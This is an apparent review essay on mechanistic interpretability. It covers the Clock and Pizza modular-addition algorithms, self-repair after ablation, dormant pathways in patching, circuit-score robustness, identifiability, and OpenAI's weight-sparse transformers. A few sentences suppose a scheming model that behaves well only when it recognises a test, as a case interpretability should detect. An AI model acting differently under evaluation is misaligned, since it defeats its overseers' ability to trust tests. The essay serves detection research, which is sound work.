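The attention mechanism in a transformer can do the multiplication. The Pizza algorithm avoids it by averaging the two points. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 is in the direction of 2, and so is the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 is in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the total by working out which line the midpoint is on, like finding which slice of a pizza it falls in. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU functions can easily produce.

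The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Networks compensate by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent.

The two algorithms predict different scores for a candidate answer *c*:

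$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. In the Clock algorithm, the right answer gets the same score whatever *a* and *b* are. In the Pizza algorithm, it gets a lower score when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this difference and two others to tell the algorithms apart:

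- **Distance irrelevance:** This is the average spread of the right answers' scores among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by the spread over all pairs. It was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network.
- **Gradient symmetricity:** This measures whether small changes to the two numbers' coordinates affect the scores in the same way. The Pizza algorithm treats the numbers symmetrically, and its network scored 99 per cent. The Clock network scored 33 per cent.
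- **Fit to the formulas:** With each of the Pizza network's main circles isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

A researcher who had thought only of the Clock algorithm might have accepted the 75 per cent as a reasonable fit to a noisy network.

The Pizza network's attention was fixed to treat both numbers equally, while the Clock network could learn what to attend to. Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with settings in between. As the influence of learned attention increased, the networks changed from Pizza to Clock fairly sharply, though some may have combined the two. These results cover only networks that arranged the numbers in clear circles. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly did so, and the methods of the rest are mostly unexplained.

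### Are they one algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reported that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks, a group of neurons responded strongly to numbers about four apart. Other groups have different spacings, and together the groups can single out one answer. This description is more general than either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, so it could be true of both even if they are different.

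The evenly spaced numbers are a kind of approximate coset, so defenders of the coset explanation could reply that the modulo 53 networks may have responded in the same way because they also use something like cosets. But the neurons in the S5 networks were nearly constant on exact cosets, and broadening the explanation to cover both cases would make it much vaguer.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made the stronger claim that Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm. They looked at all the neurons that share a frequency, meaning a particular spacing of the numbers around the circle. Under the Clock algorithm, these neurons' inputs should together place every pair of numbers on a circle, with each pair's position determined only by its sum. Under the Pizza algorithm, the pairs should fill a disc, and pairs whose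 numbers are far apart should lie near the centre. When they tested one Clock network and one Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, both produced a disc.

Their explanation starts from an earlier finding that the input to each neuron in the first hidden layer is close to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. If *θ* is a number's angle on the circle, and both waves have the same shift *φ*, then

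$$\cos(\theta_a + \varphi) + \cos(\theta_b + \varphi) = \cos\varphi\,(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b) - \sin\varphi\,(\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)$$

The sums in brackets are twice the coordinates of the Pizza algorithm's midpoint, so every such neuron depends on *a* and *b* only through that midpoint. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of new networks, the shifts were usually close to equal in both the Clock and Pizza designs. A design that kept the two numbers' coordinates side by side instead of adding them had unequal shifts and produced a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

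The disc in the published Clock network is strong evidence, because the two algorithms predict different shapes and the researchers tested a network from the original study. The mathematical argument is weaker, because it assumes that each neuron adds one wave to another, which already leaves out the products that the Clock algorithm needs. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in networks with learned attention also contain a second wave, which depends on *a* + *b*. The Clock algorithm would produce this kind of term, though they see it as a minor effect of attention.

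They also repeated the two earlier measurements on their own networks. Results for the Clock and Pizza designs overlapped, so neither measurement could always separate them, but the averages differed well beyond chance. On their measure of the distance between two sets of results, the gap in gradient symmetricity was 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the most different pair of designs. For distance irrelevance, the figures were 0.21 and 1.25. They call the two designs nearly the same in the main text but describe the 0.78 gap as a very strong difference in the appendix. The results are at least as consistent with a single method that networks use to varying degrees as with two separate algorithms or one identical algorithm.

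### What each dispute needed

To make progress on the group dispute, researchers needed an explanation detailed enough to build a working network from, a test that penalised anything the explanation left out, and a control network where the coset explanation was known to be false. Even then, they resolved the dispute for only about half of the S5 networks.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) open *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with this dispute to argue that interpretability needs a system for checking published claims. They point out that both original papers had passed peer review. They propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results; guidelines that researchers develop from what they learn there; and a way to trace each claim to its evidence and assumptions.

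A platform like this could have brought the modulo 53 experiment to light sooner, since it was a short check on someone else's results. The guidelines would have helped only if they were specific enough. Lan and colleagues suggest, for example, supporting claims with causal interventions, which Stander and colleagues did. They also suggest running the same method on a baseline where it should fail, which is much closer to what exposed the problem. They warn against treating guidelines as a checklist. Lan and colleagues also say that inconsistent methods made the two original explanations impossible to compare, but Stander and colleagues had used the same task and network design. The explanations could not be fully compared because neither was complete enough.

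Settling the Clock and Pizza dispute requires agreement on how different two networks must be before they count as using different algorithms, and more measurements of overlap won't provide that. A more direct test would be to take networks with learned attention and remove the part of their neurons' activity that depends only on *a* + *b*. If the networks stayed accurate, the Clock algorithm would be at most a minor part of how they work. If they failed, the claim that both designs use the same method would be harder to defend.

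## Why can a wrong explanation pass the tests?

The coset explanation of the permutation networks passed every intervention its proposers tried, because networks that work differently respond to those interventions in much the same way. A network's reaction to an experiment can also hide what one of its parts does, and a search can find a route to the right output that the network never normally uses. Even if researchers solve these problems, more than one explanation may fit everything they can measure.

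### Parts that compensate for each other

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that it is often a mistake to dismiss a part as unimportant and leave it out of an explanation because ablating it changes nothing. They gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, to a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion weights, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. Ablation can also disrupt later layers, so the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

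Later layers were compensating for the ablation. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which usually lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, restoring about 70 per cent of the lost score. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 developed backup heads because parts of it were randomly switched off during training. Google DeepMind didn't do this to its network, so that practice can't be the only cause of compensation.

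McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that ablation can give the same result for two very different mechanisms. Suppose that part A outputs 5 and that a later part, B, adds a number of its own:

| Mechanism | A | B | Output | B after ablating A | Output after ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B cancels A | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B backs up A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ablating A leaves the output unchanged in both cases. But A has no net effect on the output when B cancels it, whereas A normally supplies the whole answer when B backs it up. Ablating both A and B would distinguish the cases, because the output would stay at 0 in the first row and fall from 5 to 0 in the second.

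Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that networks also compensate for the loss of a single attention head, and that they do so on ordinary text. They define self-repair as:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied so much between tokens that no simple rule fitted it. Sometimes the network overcompensated, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

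Some of this repair happens without any other part changing its behaviour. Before the network calculates its final scores, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. If the right token's score is 15, enlarging it by 2 per cent adds 0.3, which offsets most of the 0.5 lost by removing a head. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

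They think circuit searches can still work, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest and partial repair won't hide them. But borderline parts are easier to misclassify, and repair can be complete on a narrow task. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, because it disturbs the size of the stream most, and either holding the rescaling fixed or patching individual paths.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem that neuroscientists have faced in mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain signal which movement is coming. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its signal soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the signal hadn't recovered by the end of the wait. These experiments suggest that either side can maintain the signal and restore it in the other,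 which neither experiment could have shown alone.

If a model that may be scheming still behaves well after researchers ablate an activation that seems to indicate a test, another part of the model may be supplying the same information. The researchers might therefore need to ablate the possible substitutes too.

One layer can also cancel part of another's output when nobody has interfered with the network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In five of the seven model families examined, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The next layer may therefore partly remove a feature that one layer adds, so an explanation can describe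 the feature correctly but be wrong that later layers build on it. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so circuits found in GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how layers interact in newer models.

### Patching a route the network doesn't use

Self-repair can make an important part look irrelevant, and patching can make an irrelevant part look important. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows the second error in a network with three hidden units. The network copies its input, *x*, to the first and third units and leaves the second at zero. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it always equals *x*, and the first unit has no effect on it.

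Suppose a researcher patches activations from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The first and second units, in full | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction midway between the first and second units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch gives the same result as patching the third unit, and it would do so for any pair of inputs. The first unit changes with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second can affect the output but is always zero without the patch. The patch uses the change in the first unit to activate the second, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. A researcher could wrongly conclude from the result that the network stores *x* along the patched direction. You can see the error in the third row,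 where replacing both units completely has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the indirect object. Earlier work had shown that certain attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. The team used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction that carries this signal, first in the MLP's activations and then in the residual stream. They measured how far each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction of 100 per cent would remove the lead, and anything more would put the wrong name ahead on average.

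| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect later layers | 127.5% | 63.1% |

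Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the lead. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that has no influence on the MLP's output. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. An MLP can contain many misleading directions. This one has 3,072 units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activations have no effect on the output.

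Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, objected to calling this an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that the check also rejects directions that are obviously right. They apply it to the third unit of the three-unit network, which does carry *x*. When they remove the part of that direction that can't affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

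This result depends on the length of the direction they patch with. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and they use the shortened version, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of standard length. Under that definition, the hidden units become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The third unit then passes, but so does the misleading direction. This network's output depends on a single direction, so removing everything else always leaves that one. The network is too small to show whether the check works.

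The objection about GPT-2 is stronger. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the main measure can show a large effect when the probabilities have barely changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the wrong name has the remaining probability, the right name's lead has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several parts often contribute to one answer, so a part that removes half of the lead can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

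The two teams agree about where the signal is. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got about 70 per cent accuracy in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. The teams disagree mainly about what to call a direction that changes the output through an unusual route. Such a direction may be good enough for someone who only wants to change the output, but it's the wrong one for finding out how the network normally works.

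The same problem could explain why earlier researchers could change a fact in a language model by editing a layer's weights, whether or not the fact seemed to be stored in that layer. According to Makelov and colleagues, such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the fact. Wu and colleagues criticise the supporting experiment because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. The direction only had to make the model give the other fact's answer, so it might not work for any other pair. They recommend finding directions with many examples and testing them on different ones.

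### Scores that depend on the method

A circuit's score can also mislead because it depends on how it is calculated. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reviews how researchers ablate circuits and tests variations of these methods on three published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit. Small, seemingly reasonable changes in method often led to significantly different scores, so a figure such as 87 per cent applies only to the method used to produce it.

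Some of the choices matter because of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda compared three ways of ablating one head of a small Pythia model, on the tokens where it helped most. The rescaling enlarged the rest of the stream on about 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 99 per cent when they replaced it with its average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the right token's score even though that head had been helping.

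A circuit that matches the full model well should score 1 on the usual measure of how much of a behaviour it reproduces, but scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.07 and 3.48 for circuits that process two types of ambiguous sentence in different models. The first circuit reproduces very little of the behaviour, while the second favours the expected answer far more strongly than the full model does. The second circuit may lack parts that normally suppress the answer, like the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit.

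Adding features moved the scores slowly towards 1, but some additions made the match worse. If a circuit lacks both parts that help and parts that hinder, the errors can cancel and produce a score near 1. A researcher who stops adding parts at that point will have a good score but an incomplete explanation. Averaging across examples can hide errors in the same way, because overconfidence on some examples can offset underconfidence on others. Comparing the circuit with the model on each example would reveal these errors.

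Researchers can protect themselves by choosing the ablation and the measure before they see the results, then repeating the test with other reasonable choices. If the preferred explanation beats its rival under all of them, the exact score matters less. If the winner depends on the choice, the test hasn't separated the two explanations.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A method that finds a convincing mechanism in a trained network may also find one where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent activity in a dead fish. Lan and colleagues summarise the paper as warning that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of spurious patterns. The paper therefore recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, measuring its uncertainty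 and comparing it with explicit alternatives.

The most obvious alternative is a network with random weights. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2018 study of popular methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a model's decision. Some of these methods gave nearly the same results whether or not the model had been trained. Lan and colleagues suggest baselines such as random networks, shuffled weights and scrambled labels, all of which should make a method's results worse. The price-check study of Alpaca shows why such baselines are useful, since its search scored almost as well on an untrained network as it did for one of the rejected explanations.

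The right control isn't always obvious. Patrawala and colleagues tested how unusual it was for two layers to score below −0.1 on their scale. If each layer's output were a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from the average. But real layers' outputs lie in some directions more often than others, which makes them more likely to oppose each other by chance. When the researchers used unrelated outputs from the actual layers as the baseline, −0.1 was typically only about three standard deviations from the average. They also examined OLMo 7B, an open model, at several stages of training. They found no consistent pattern 5 per cent of the way through, and first saw one in the middle layers at 21 per cent. This is better evidence that the model learned the pattern, because it compares the model with an earlier version of itself.

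A good result on random networks rules out the possibility that the method finds structure everywhere, but the trained network could still be using a different mechanism. To rule that out, researchers need a control like the networks that add modulo 53, which had learned their task but couldn't have used the proposed mechanism.

### Can the evidence single out one explanation?

Even if researchers avoid all these mistakes and can test a network on every possible input, several explanations may remain. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, in which the evidence cannot single out one of the candidate answers. Lan and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched tiny networks exhaustively and found that different circuits could match the same behaviour equally well, and that a single circuit could have more than one interpretation.

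A small example shows how this can happen. A network has two true-or-false inputs and must decide whether they differ. It has four units:

| Unit | Equals 1 when | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| P | At least one input is true | +1 |
| Q | Both inputs are true | −1 |
| R | Only the first input is true | +1 |
| S | Only the second input is true | +1 |

The network answers "different" if the total is above 0.5. There are 16 ways to keep some of the units and set the rest to zero, and six of them give the right answer on all four possible inputs. The two smallest circuits that work are P with Q, and R with S, and both pass the test of sufficiency perfectly. Someone who found P and Q would say that the network checks whether at least one input is true but not both, while someone who found R and S would say that it checks for each of the two ways the inputs can differ.

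In this case, the completeness test resolves the disagreement, which the sufficiency test alone couldn't do. Only the list of all four units passes the completeness test, so the correct explanation is that the network uses both methods.

Someone could also describe P and Q as a check that the inputs are neither both false nor both true, but that is the same explanation in other words. Counting the explanations that pass a test can therefore make the problem look worse than it is, unless someone first decides which ones differ in more than wording.

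Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network is a harder case. They note that the distinction between its real and dormant directions is artificial, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden units can turn the misleading direction into the real one. Nothing in such a small network favours one set of coordinates over another. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. These are separate parts of the network, which is a reason to prefer the description that keeps them apart.

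### When the map does the work

Identifiability gets worse if researchers can use any map between a network and a causal model. According to Lan and colleagues, theoretical work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) suggests that causal abstraction then becomes too permissive to be informative. The two hypotheses about the network that adds three digits, that it starts with *x* + *y* or with *y* + *z*, illustrate why.

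Two assumptions are enough to make both hypotheses pass every test. The network must give the right total for all 1,000 inputs, and some layer must have a different pattern of activations for each one. A researcher can then make a table that lists the input behind each pattern, and use it as the map:

1. To swap *x* + *y*, look up the base and source inputs, such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 9).
2. Take *x* and *y* from the source and *z* from the base, which gives (4, 5, 3).
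3. Find the activations for (4, 5, 3) in the table and put them into the network.
4. The network outputs 12, as the first hypothesis predicts.

To support the rival hypothesis, the researcher takes only *x* from the base and looks up (1, 5, 9) instead. The network then outputs 15, as that hypothesis predicts. Both hypotheses score 100 per cent on all million pairs of inputs, even though the network might not calculate either sum. The table determines which values are combined, and the network only adds up the input it is given.

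Distributed alignment search doesn't allow tables like this because it only searches fixed linear directions. This restriction makes its results more informative, but it relies on the assumption that networks store information along such directions. It also doesn't rule out every wrong explanation, since the misleading direction in the three-unit network is linear too.

Testing on new inputs also helps. A table made from one set of prompts has no entries for other prompts, so it would fail at once on a language model, which can receive far more prompts than anyone could list. The directions the search found in an untrained Alpaca also failed on new inputs. For the three-digit task, though, the table can cover every possible input, so there are no new ones to test.

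Another response is to prefer simpler explanations and count the map as part of the explanation. The table has 1,000 rows, so it is no shorter than a list of everything the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly connect understanding with compression, because a good explanation uses regularities to describe many observations briefly. They add that brevity isn't enough, because compressing a computer file doesn't make its contents easier to understand.

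A preference for simplicity can also lead to the wrong answer, because training doesn't necessarily produce the simplest mechanism. In the network that compares two inputs, "P and Q" is a simpler explanation than "P and Q, together with R and S", but it leaves out half of what the network does. Simplicity is better used to choose between explanations that have passed the same tests than as a substitute for testing.

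Ayonrinde and Jaburi would also require more than matching outputs. They call an explanation faithful if the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's own activations. This rules out an explanation that reaches the right answer by different steps. They also argue that each network has one ideal explanation of its behaviour, based on its internal structure, which would give researchers something definite to look for. But the faithfulness requirement leaves open how much detail to include, and a complete list of the network's calculations would meet it perfectly without helping anyone understand them.

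### Accepting several explanations and stating assumptions

Researchers could keep every explanation that passes the tests and claim only what those explanations have in common, so they may not need to settle on one. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for whatever stays the same across training runs, conditions and levels of description. They cite studies in which a circuit's general method stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, although the parts that carried it out changed. In such cases, a claim about the method is safer than a claim about a specific attention head.

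Whether this is enough depends on the question. If a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test under every surviving explanation, a developer has learned something important, even if the explanations differ about which layer does the recognising. If one explanation is that the model only recognises artificial-looking text, the developer needs another experiment. Hu and colleagues suggest showing what a part does, and not only that it matters, by predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect and which later quantities should change or stay the same.

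Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers with causal claims should list the assumptions that the claims depend on, test at least one, and explain what would change if any of them were false. Economists already expect this of studies that claim to measure a cause. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions:

- **The circuit is complete:** No other part contributes to the behaviour. Backup heads break this assumption.
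- **The patch uses only the intended route:** It doesn't activate a pathway that is normally dormant, as in the three-unit network.
- **The measure reflects the behaviour of interest:** A large fall in one name's lead may not meet this condition if the answer never changes.

They checked ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five presented a good test score as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. Only two clearly separated the score from the claim, and both, including the one by Makelov and colleagues, were mainly about how these tests can fail.

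The audit is limited evidence about the whole field. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person classified them. Two people then classified another 30 and again found no dedicated sections, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't normally show whether the main text had one. They agreed in only 57 per cent of cases on how much the paper disclosed.

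The proposal doesn't depend on those numbers, and it would take researchers little effort. Listing assumptions can't make an explanation true, and researchers may leave out the one that turns out to be false. For example, Wang and colleagues looked for backup heads in their original study of the indirect-object circuit, but nobody had yet described the dormant-pathway problem. Still, a stated assumption gives the next team something specific to test. If researchers state that their patch uses only the normal route, another team can patch the whole layer and see whether the effect disappears.

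## How close have small models come to full explanation?

Most of the explanations so far describe networks that nobody designed to be easy to explain. Researchers can also train networks in ways that make them easier to explain. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in November 2025 with weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights are zero. The circuits for closing strings and counting brackets come from these models.

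### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models are close to GPT-2 in design, and most have eight layers. They were trained on Python code that larger OpenAI models generated, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code.

After every training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights in use and lowers the number it keeps over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. Having so few connections discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units.

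For a network of a given size, keeping fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, probably because there were more places to put the same number of connections. The method needs far more computation than ordinary training, which limits how large these models can get.

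To measure how easy the models are to explain, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. In one, the model chooses between reading and writing a file, judging by the file's name. In another, it chooses what follows the variable in a `for` or `while` loop. For each task, a pruning algorithm gives every node an on-off switch, where a node can be as small as one neuron or one entry that a layer reads from the residual stream. It freezes the nodes that are off at their average activation on ordinary code, and looks for the switch settings that minimise

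$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes left on}$$

Here *λ* sets the penalty for each extra node. Each switch is either on or off, so the algorithm uses a smooth approximation to calculate which way to push it. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Circuit size is only an indirect measure of understanding, so they also worked through three circuits from two models by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and nobody has checked the other tasks as closely.

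### Two circuits in detail

In the circuit that closes strings, the attention head uses the quote-detecting neuron's signal as its key, which determines how much attention a position receives. It uses the quote-type signal as its value, which is what it copies. The head's query, which is compared with the keys, is nearly the same at every position, so the head attends to whichever position has the strongest key. Fixing the query at a constant raised the model's loss on ordinary code by only 0.000026 per token, which supports treating the query as constant.

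One entry the head writes to has much the same meaning outside the task. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked it as a clear example, but some of the circuit's other nodes respond to unrelated things in ordinary code.

The bracket circuit works in three steps:

1. The token for an opening bracket writes a signal to three entries in the residual stream.
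2. A head in layer 2 combines these into one "open bracket" value. It attends to every earlier position equally, so its output is the average of that value over the text so far.
3. A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes or no. It has a fixed alternative to attend to, called an attention sink, which absorbs its attention unless the average is high. When the average is high enough, the head tells the rest of the model to close two brackets.

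The second step is where the faults come from. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, the head computes

$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{\text{opening brackets so far}}{\text{tokens so far}}$$

The depth signal is the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. Two brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, but two in 100 give 0.02, the same as one in 50. This is why the third step mistook long nested lists for flat ones. The errors varied with the signal's strength, and Gao and colleagues saw them in the complete model as well as the pruned circuit, so pruning didn't create the fault.

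The other predicted failure, in which a stray bracket in a comment makes a flat list look nested, is weaker evidence for the averaging. A model that instead kept a running count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, would make the same mistake, but a longer list wouldn't mislead it. The long-list test therefore separates the two explanations, while the comment test only rules out a model that ignores comments.

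Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists, which suggests that they too use something like an average. But nobody traced the error inside them, so they might fail on longer text for another reason. This is still the best example of an explanation that predicts a failure. The researchers used the circuit to work out what kind of input to try, and what they learned from an unusual model carried over to ordinary ones.

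### What the three circuits leave out

The main components of each circuit also have connections to the rest of the network:

| Circuit | Connections to the rest of the network | How sure Gao and colleagues are |
|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Confident |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 from parts that the description omits | Reasonably confident |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | They believe it, from inspecting the circuit |

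They think someone could eventually trace the first circuit without knowing the task in advance, but doubt that anyone could do this for the other two. This matters because a developer looking for scheming might not know which task to start from.

They also simplified the bracket circuit by hand. For example, layer 3 mostly repeats and strengthens the depth signal from layer 2, so they removed it and scaled up the earlier signal to compensate. They first checked that replacing layer 3's signal with a multiple of layer 2's did less than a fifth as much damage as zeroing it. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

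The circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. Swapping activations that should be equivalent worked for some tasks but not others, partly because some nodes carry information in how strongly they are active. The depth signal, for instance, has to distinguish among text outside a list, in a flat list, and in a nested list. In the more complicated tasks, a concept is also spread across several nodes that do other jobs as well.

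In early experiments, resampling the activations outside the circuit was also a much harder test than replacing them with averages. Gao and colleagues argue that using averages is still a reasonable test, because an unnatural value should break a circuit far more often than it helps one.

### Did pruning find the model's own method?

That argument is less reassuring if the pruning algorithm can select which nodes to switch off. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and repeated the comparison with a dense model. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, as expected. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked easy to interpret, but several didn't match what the complete model was doing.

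In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people have different genders. Two rules then give the same answers:

| Rule | Leo, then Mia | Leo, then Alex |
|---|---|---|
| Match the gender of the first name | him | him |
| Give the opposite gender to the second name | him | her |

The complete model was right on 81 per cent of sentences with two people of the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs were small but followed only the second rule, so they didn't reflect how the complete model works.

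Drori also looked for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, continuing a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". Pruning found one with about 30 nodes that gave the requested word around 95 per cent probability. The normal task of choosing "he" or "she" needed only about 10 nodes. So pruning could build a behaviour by selecting nodes that had never worked together in that way, though it needed more of them.

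Some of this comes from the rescaling of the residual stream, which amplifies what little remains after pruning. Holding the rescaling fixed made the circuits much larger. In one model, it also made them better at predicting the complete model's behaviour on new sentences, but in another it made them worse.

Drori set unwanted nodes to zero instead of to their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, even choosing between "he" and "she" would have needed about 100 nodes. The results therefore don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. The evidence is strongest for the bracket circuit, which predicted errors in the complete model. The 16-fold figure is more open to doubt because it depends on pruned circuits for all 20 tasks. Drori suggests finding a pruning method that passes a good test of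 faithfulness, then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

A commenter on Drori's post proposed a harder test in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to ablate to maximize the loss. A circuit that works only because the ablated nodes happen to cancel out would fail this test. The adversary needs some limits, since it could otherwise break a good circuit by exploiting random noise.

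### Bridges to an existing model

A sparse model is a new model, so a circuit inside it doesn't directly explain the dense models people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before each attention or MLP layer, a bridge translates activations between the two models in both directions. Training penalises poor translations. It also adjusts the sparse model so that hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, give nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

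They tested the bridges on two behaviours in a four-layer dense model. For the first, they gave it a double-quoted string, found a node in the sparse model that tracks the type of quote, and worked out how its activation would differ for a single-quoted string. They translated that difference across the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. This steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote.

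For the second, they used the fact that `while True` needs a colon after it and `return True` needs a new line. Moving a node towards its `while True` value made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, though the effect was weaker.

These results show that changes chosen in the sparse model can have the intended effect in the dense one, but the changes could be working through a dormant pathway, so the dense model may normally get its answer by different steps. The researchers also picked the nodes by hand, and the hybrids in training crossed between the models only once. As further support, they report that tokens that are hard for a sparse model tend to be hard for a dense one, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models with different mechanisms could show the same pattern, since some tokens are harder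 to predict than others.

### What is a single weight for?

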